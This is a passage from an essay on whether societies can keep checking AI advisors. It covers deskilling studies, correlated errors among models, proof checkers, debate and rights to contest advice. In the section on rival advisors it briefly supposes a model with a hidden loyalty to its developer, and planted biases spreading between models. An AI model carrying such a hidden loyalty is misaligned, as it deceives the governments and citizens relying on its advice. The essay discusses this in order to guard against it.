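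The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

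The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the centres also carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more people from their waiting lists. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published criticisms, adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

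A later trial found no lasting harm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. The last figure was no different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the share stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent throughout. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma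 detection* (2025) followed a single centre for three years and also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have paid less attention while they were used to having help, and might have recovered if they had stopped using it. A fall within three months, among doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, looks more like reduced attention than lost knowledge. That would reassure a hospital that can turn its AI off, but a society that depends on its advisor would never have a period without it in which people could recover.

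### Evidence from people who are still learning

Experiments on learners are more relevant to later generations. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 17 per cent lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them without help.

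How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who scored well may simply have been more interested in learning.

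*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, participants did worse on their own and gave up more easily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available, but they may have been weaker to begin with.

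*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, found no harm after researchers took the AI away, and modest gains among less educated participants. But its follow-up questions came immediately after the task and concerned the same problem, so they did not test whether participants could solve a new one.

The learning experiments lasted minutes or hours, and the medical studies lasted months or at most a few years. None followed students whose teachers had already lost the skill, so any claim about generations is an extrapolation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that ordinary data on AI use mostly record people using skills they already have, and are much less useful for telling whether newcomers are acquiring any. A slow decline in skill could therefore continue for years before anyone measured it.

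### How an early advisor keeps its place

As people lose the ability to check advice, they find it harder to replace their advisor, which makes trust lock-in more likely. Forethought points out that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early product can gain a lead that has little to do with its quality.

Suppose a ministry's current AI advisor answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a new one answers 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 14 questions, and the new advisor will be right on nine or ten of those. Experts who can work out the answers themselves will eventually see that the new advisor is better. Officials who cannot may judge it by how often it agrees with the current advisor, which would give the new advisor a score of about 86 out of 100 and the current one a perfect score.

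When results arrive quickly, they can show whether advice was good. Forethought expects good forecasting tools to win users through impressive track records. It worries more about tools for identifying misinformation, because a tool that people trusted to decide what is true would have enormous influence and be very hard to displace. A track record would do little to help people choose between advisors on laboratory safety, because accidents are so rare.

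Forethought's main remedy is to let outsiders inspect how these tools work and behave, so that people can use the records to settle disputes about which one deserves trust. It also suspects that careful developers would make things worse if they stayed out of the market for fear of causing lock-in, because someone else's tool would then gain the early lead. Both points seem right, but inspection will help only while enough people can understand what they are inspecting.

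### Skills that people can do without

Societies have given up many skills without harm. Most people, for example, are slower at mental arithmetic than they would be without calculators. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that calculators are highly reliable, that arithmetic is a narrow skill and that mistakes in it usually do little harm. They think language models are different, partly because the models are not yet reliable at everything people use them for, though this reason will weaken as models improve. Their other reason is that people could lose general abilities such as critical reasoning, which they also need for judging the models, and better models would not remove that danger.

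AI can also teach. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work that had previously been beyond them, and developers reported learning new skills. These are self-reports rather than test results, but an AI tutor available at any hour could plausibly train more safety engineers than universities do now. If the tutor ran on the same model as the advisor, though, it would probably teach the advisor's mistakes too.

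The most hopeful possibility is that checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. If advice worked like this, later generations could still check it even if they lost the ability to produce it.

### Proofs that few people understand

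Mathematics is a good test of this hope. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which its AI solved open problems across most areas of mathematics, far faster than mathematicians could absorb them.

Mathematicians can confirm a proof they don't understand by using a proof checker, such as Lean. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems with formal proofs of this kind, including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. The program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so confident or persuasive writing by an AI system doesn't affect the result.

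People still have some work to do when a proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. The post treats such code as important evidence but recommends certain tests before relying on it if AI wrote it. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

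Someone also has to confirm that the code proves the intended theorem and not a slightly different one. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. Reading a statement is far less work than reading a proof, but the reader has to understand what the problem means.

Mathematicians who can only confirm results also can't use the ideas behind them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if the relevant specialists understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them. Without that understanding, they would have to go back to the AI for every further step.

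STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has decided to require authors to show that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that authors who do this probably won't be able to explain their results or answer questions. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

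A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody interrupts with a question. Still, the rule gives researchers a reason to learn what is in their own papers. Such checks also take a lot of time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which would take almost 700 hours at 25 minutes each.

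### Whether advice could have a proof checker

Strategic advice has nothing equivalent to Lean, because its conclusions rest on facts about the world as well as on logic. A program could check part of the case for the minister's laboratory, such as whether air flows into the dangerous rooms rather than out at every combination of fan speeds. But it could not confirm that technicians will keep the doors shut.

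A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. If the case for a military intervention needs ten independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that they all are. Matching a formal statement to its intended meaning is also much harder for policy advice than in mathematics, where mathematicians can usually agree on what a theorem says. Officials and the public, for example, may disagree about what makes a laboratory safe.

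Warnings are easier to check than reassurances. If an advisor reports a fault in a ventilation system, it can say where the fault is, and an engineer of modest ability can go and look. To check a report that there is no fault, the engineer has to search the whole design. People with little skill could therefore still make good use of an advisor's warnings, but they would be in most danger when it wrongly told them that something was safe.

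### Practice without AI

The obvious remedy for deskilling is to bring back the practice that AI displaced, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls this straightforward in principle. Renewed practice works best for people who once had the skill. Those who never learned it need teachers, so a society has to start retraining before the last experienced teachers retire.

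Bainbridge suggested that operators could stay in practice by running the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. Practising on real work can harm the people it serves. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 31.9 per cent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 per cent with it. At those rates, if they examined 200 of every 1,000 patients without AI to stay in practice, they would miss growths in about 15 patients that AI would have helped them find.

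A ministry could avoid most of this harm by having officials write their own assessment before they see the advisor's. The final decision would still benefit from the advice, and officials would learn where they, or occasionally the advisor, had gone wrong. If a ministry did this for 50 decisions a year and each took two weeks of an official's time, it would need about two extra members of staff. Officials might not have two weeks to do this before an urgent decision.

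Simulated crises are safer to practise on, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of fixed responses. Trainers could also plant mistakes in the advice to keep officials alert, but Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it.

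People may also avoid the practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot after stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform, where they could record participants' screens. Bainbridge knew of the opposite problem at an automated plant, where the night-shift operators switched it to manual unless managers were present.

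Supervised examinations could give people a reason to practise. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice website where nobody enforced limits on AI, and linked their records to entry lists for supervised contests that ban it. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute for practice. Safety engineers could sit similar examinations, but they would have to repeat them throughout their careers, because someone who passes at 25 may have lost the skill by 50.

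A society might need only a few hundred people with these skills in each important field to check the most serious decisions, if they had regular work to practise on and students to teach. But rival societies that did without these experts would save money, and bright students might not want to spend their lives on work that a machine does better. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. If the advisor had made no serious mistake in 30 years, a government looking for savings would find it easy to cut that investment.

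## Several advisors and the power to contest them

A government that has lost its human experts could still ask other AI systems to check its advisor. It would then depend on AI advice but not on any single system, so it could drop an advisor that failed and keep using the others.

Suppose three advisors assess whether a laboratory is safe. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), so three mediocre advisors would be safer than one excellent one.

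But several systems can fail together for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each advisor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, they will all be wrong about once in 1,000 cases, roughly 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Consulting ten advisors instead of three would hardly help, because the shared cause would affect all ten.

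### Programs that fail together

Engineers have used this kind of redundancy in software for decades. In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer compares their results or takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than independent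 programs would have, and in some cases eight failed at once. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

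Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrected errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that most of the group shared.

Some shared mistakes came from ambiguities in the specification. Similarly, if a ministry asks three advisors whether its laboratory is "safe", all three may misread the question in the same way. Engineers have sometimes commissioned separate specifications and compared them before programming began. A ministry could likewise let the laboratory's opponents put their own question to the advisors.

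### How alike AI models are

AI models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

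A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

The most relevant evidence about current models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

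n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1.8.

A government that ignored the correlation between advisors' mistakes would give their agreement too much weight. Suppose one laboratory design in ten is unsafe, and an advisor approves every safe design and a tenth of the unsafe ones. After one approval, the chance that the design is unsafe is 1.1 per cent. A second, independent approval would cut this to 0.11 per cent. If the two advisors' mistakes about unsafe designs had a correlation of 0.56, the second approval would cut it only to about 0.67 per cent.

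Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who give an event a 10 per cent chance will both be far off if it happens.

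All these results concern ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. Advisors might share more or fewer of their gravest mistakes, and testing is unlikely to show which. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. To confirm that three advisors are all wrong no more than once in a million cases, a government would have to test them on about three million comparable questions without all three failing on any of them. Nobody could run such a test, so the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption.

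### Why the errors coincide

Some of the correlation probably arises because strong models no longer make easy mistakes, so their remaining ones fall on questions that are hard for everybody. But Goel's team found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and when Hossain and colleagues allowed for difficulty in their main test, the correlation between leading models barely changed.

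Shared training data is another likely cause. Developers collect much of the same public text, so a falsehood repeated across the internet can reach every model. They also use similar designs and train their models on similar human feedback. Some train on the output of other companies' models, and the internet now contains so much AI writing that a developer can do this without meaning to. An error or a planted bias could spread this way from one company's model to its competitors' models.

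Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the basic design may not be enough to make models differ. When Hossain's team gave small models extra training on people's preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated. This training alone therefore does not seem to explain the pattern.

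There are also few suppliers. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers are further behind. The leading three are all American, so one government can put pressure on all of them. Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

A government could try to make its group of advisors more independent by adding weaker models. When Hossain's team added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group went from being worth about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weaker advisors may therefore be more useful for raising objections that a stronger advisor has to answer than for voting.

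Buying advisors from different companies doesn't guarantee their independence either. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with a shared ancestry were no more likely than unrelated ones to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the company mattered, but only modestly on the same kind of question. A government would do better to measure how often its advisors are wrong on the same questions than to count the companies that made them.

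### Rivals who check one another

Having advisors with different owners protects better against capture than against honest mistakes. If OpenAI's model had a hidden loyalty to OpenAI, Google's model would be unlikely to share it and might expose it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman suggests that political parties and states that distrust one another should each train their own advisor, or have people they trust audit a shared one, and then see whether the answers agree.

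He compares this with science. Religions disagree about how the world began, but scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, and that agreement impresses people who cannot read the evidence themselves. Similarly, conservatives might believe an unwelcome fact if they heard it from an AI system their own side had built.

When rival advisors agree, that is good evidence that their answer doesn't come from a bias only one side has. If Republican and Democratic advisors both say that a vaccine is safe, party loyalty is a poor explanation. But both may have learned the same mistake from the same medical literature. Scientists' agreement about dinosaurs is more convincing because they can check their theories against rocks and fossils, while advisors that agree about an untested technology may have no similar evidence to check their answer against.

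Shulman thinks the proposal would work well once everyone knows how to build advanced AI. It is much harder to apply earlier, when one country or company is ahead. A country that is behind cannot build an equally good advisor to check the leader's, and the leader may refuse to hand over its model for inspection because its lead gives it bargaining power. Even a full inspection could miss a hidden instruction. Shulman points out that Russia and China cannot find every security flaw in Windows, despite having strong reasons to look.

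Within one country, rivals can supervise an advisor together. Shulman mentions the American Federal Election Commission, which includes members of both main parties because neither would trust a referee chosen by the other. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes a government agency, non-partisan in practice as well as in name, that would use AI to inform decisions or openly review how other departments use it. He also wants opposition parties to get powerful AI tools at about the same time as the government, and suggests making it illegal to pay developers to make their AI favour the payer.

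An agency like this could become another single point of failure if every department relied on its approval. The open and auditable tools that Forethought recommends would reduce this danger, because a newspaper or a foreign university could repeat the agency's review. Forethought also expects fewer people to build misleading tools if outsiders can easily expose them.

### Debate before a human judge

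When advisors disagree, someone has to work out which is right. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. A judge who could not find the flaw in the laboratory's design might still recognise it once a debater pointed it out. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so honest debaters would tend to win.

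The method has worked well in some experiments. In 2024 a team led by Akbir Khan had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not see. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could tell which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help.

*SLMJury* (2026) is less encouraging. It had small AI models debate whether an answer was correct, and no debating group did better than its strongest member working alone. The best group was right 87.0 per cent of the time, while its strongest member scored 87.8 per cent alone. No human judge took part, so this did not directly test the 2018 proposal, but it does show that discussion can lead a good judge to abandon the right answer.

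Judges in Khan's experiment could rely on genuine quotations. A minister who hears two advisors argue about whether an enemy is bluffing has much less evidence to go on. She may side with the more persuasive one, and Hackenburg's experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when an AI system tells them something false. Debate also fails if both debaters miss the same flaw, because neither will mention it.

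### What a right to challenge requires

Even a government with excellent advisors may leave its citizens with no say. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit how far people can take part in or understand them. Public decisions bind people who disagree with them, so Danaher thinks the way governments reach them has to be legitimate as well as accurate. He considers the risk that people might be unable to follow an algorithm's reasoning, even if they could see all of it, at least as serious as the secrecy that worries many critics.

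He considers two responses, resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work without endangering other things people value. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only through the violations of public rights and duties that result from it.

If Volkov is right, citizens could accept advice they do not fully understand as long as they kept their rights against it. One of those rights would be contestability, the practical ability of affected people and institutions to challenge advice and have someone independent re-examine it. Contestability also matters for existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI need not permanently disempower people who can still make effective decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement.

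People who live near the proposed laboratory might have a legal right to object but be unable to use it without access to the advisor's report, the question the ministry asked, the data the ministry supplied and the exact version of the model. With these, they could change one assumption, such as how often technicians leave doors open, and see whether the answer changed. The British sub-postmasters could hardly defend themselves without comparable records from Horizon. Where a government has to keep the data secret, members of the opposition with security clearance could examine it on the public's behalf.

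The residents would also need time to use this material. If the ministry published the report on Friday and began work on Monday, nobody could test the report first. The residents would also need engineers and a different AI system to help them, paid for from a fund the ministry does not control, so that the ministry could not dismiss its critics the way the Post Office dismissed its accountants.

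Finally, someone must have the authority to suspend the decision while an independent body reviews the objection. If that body finds the ventilation fault only after the laboratory has opened, it may be too late.

### The price of disagreement

The benefit of several advisors depends heavily on what the government does when they disagree. In the table, three advisors review laboratory designs. Each wrongly approves 10 per cent of unsafe designs and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe ones. The numbers are invented, and the advisors' mistakes are independent of one another.

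| Rule for approving a design | Unsafe designs approved | Safe designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor decides | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can approve | 27% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14% |

If a minister can keep asking until one advisor approves her laboratory, having three advisors is nearly three times as dangerous as having one. She could do this in good faith, because people readily believe that the advisor who agrees with them is the wisest. Shulman doubts that many people would buy an AI system that openly promised to lie to them, but he expects some to want one that protects their beliefs and is described more respectably.

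Finnveden suggests a partial remedy. People may be more willing to support a good method of inquiry before they know its conclusions, because they expect it to prove them right. A government could therefore choose its advisors and voting rule before anyone proposes a laboratory, and publish every answer, even those it dislikes.

Requiring all three advisors to approve makes an unsafe laboratory much less likely to open, but it also blocks one safe laboratory in seven. Some of the blocked laboratories might have produced vaccines. Correlated mistakes would weaken both effects, and if the advisors always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would give the same results as a single advisor.

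A rule that lets any advisor stop a decision works best when stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely by following backup procedures. Keeping a virus laboratory closed for another month is usually safe too. But during an epidemic, waiting a month to settle a disagreement about a vaccine could lead to thousands of deaths.

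Opponents could also use challenges to paralyse a government. A party that controlled one of the advisors could have it object to everything, and a foreign state might pay for repeated appeals. To limit deadlock, suspensions of contested decisions could expire after a fixed period unless an independent panel renewed them, with longer periods for irreversible decisions. However, a government could then wait for a suspension to expire and proceed over its critics' objections.

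Some decisions leave no time to challenge an advisor. A minister with ten minutes to judge a missile warning cannot hold a hearing or a debate. People can contest the advisor's role only beforehand, when they decide which independent sensors must confirm an attack and which officials can refuse to act on the advisor's word.
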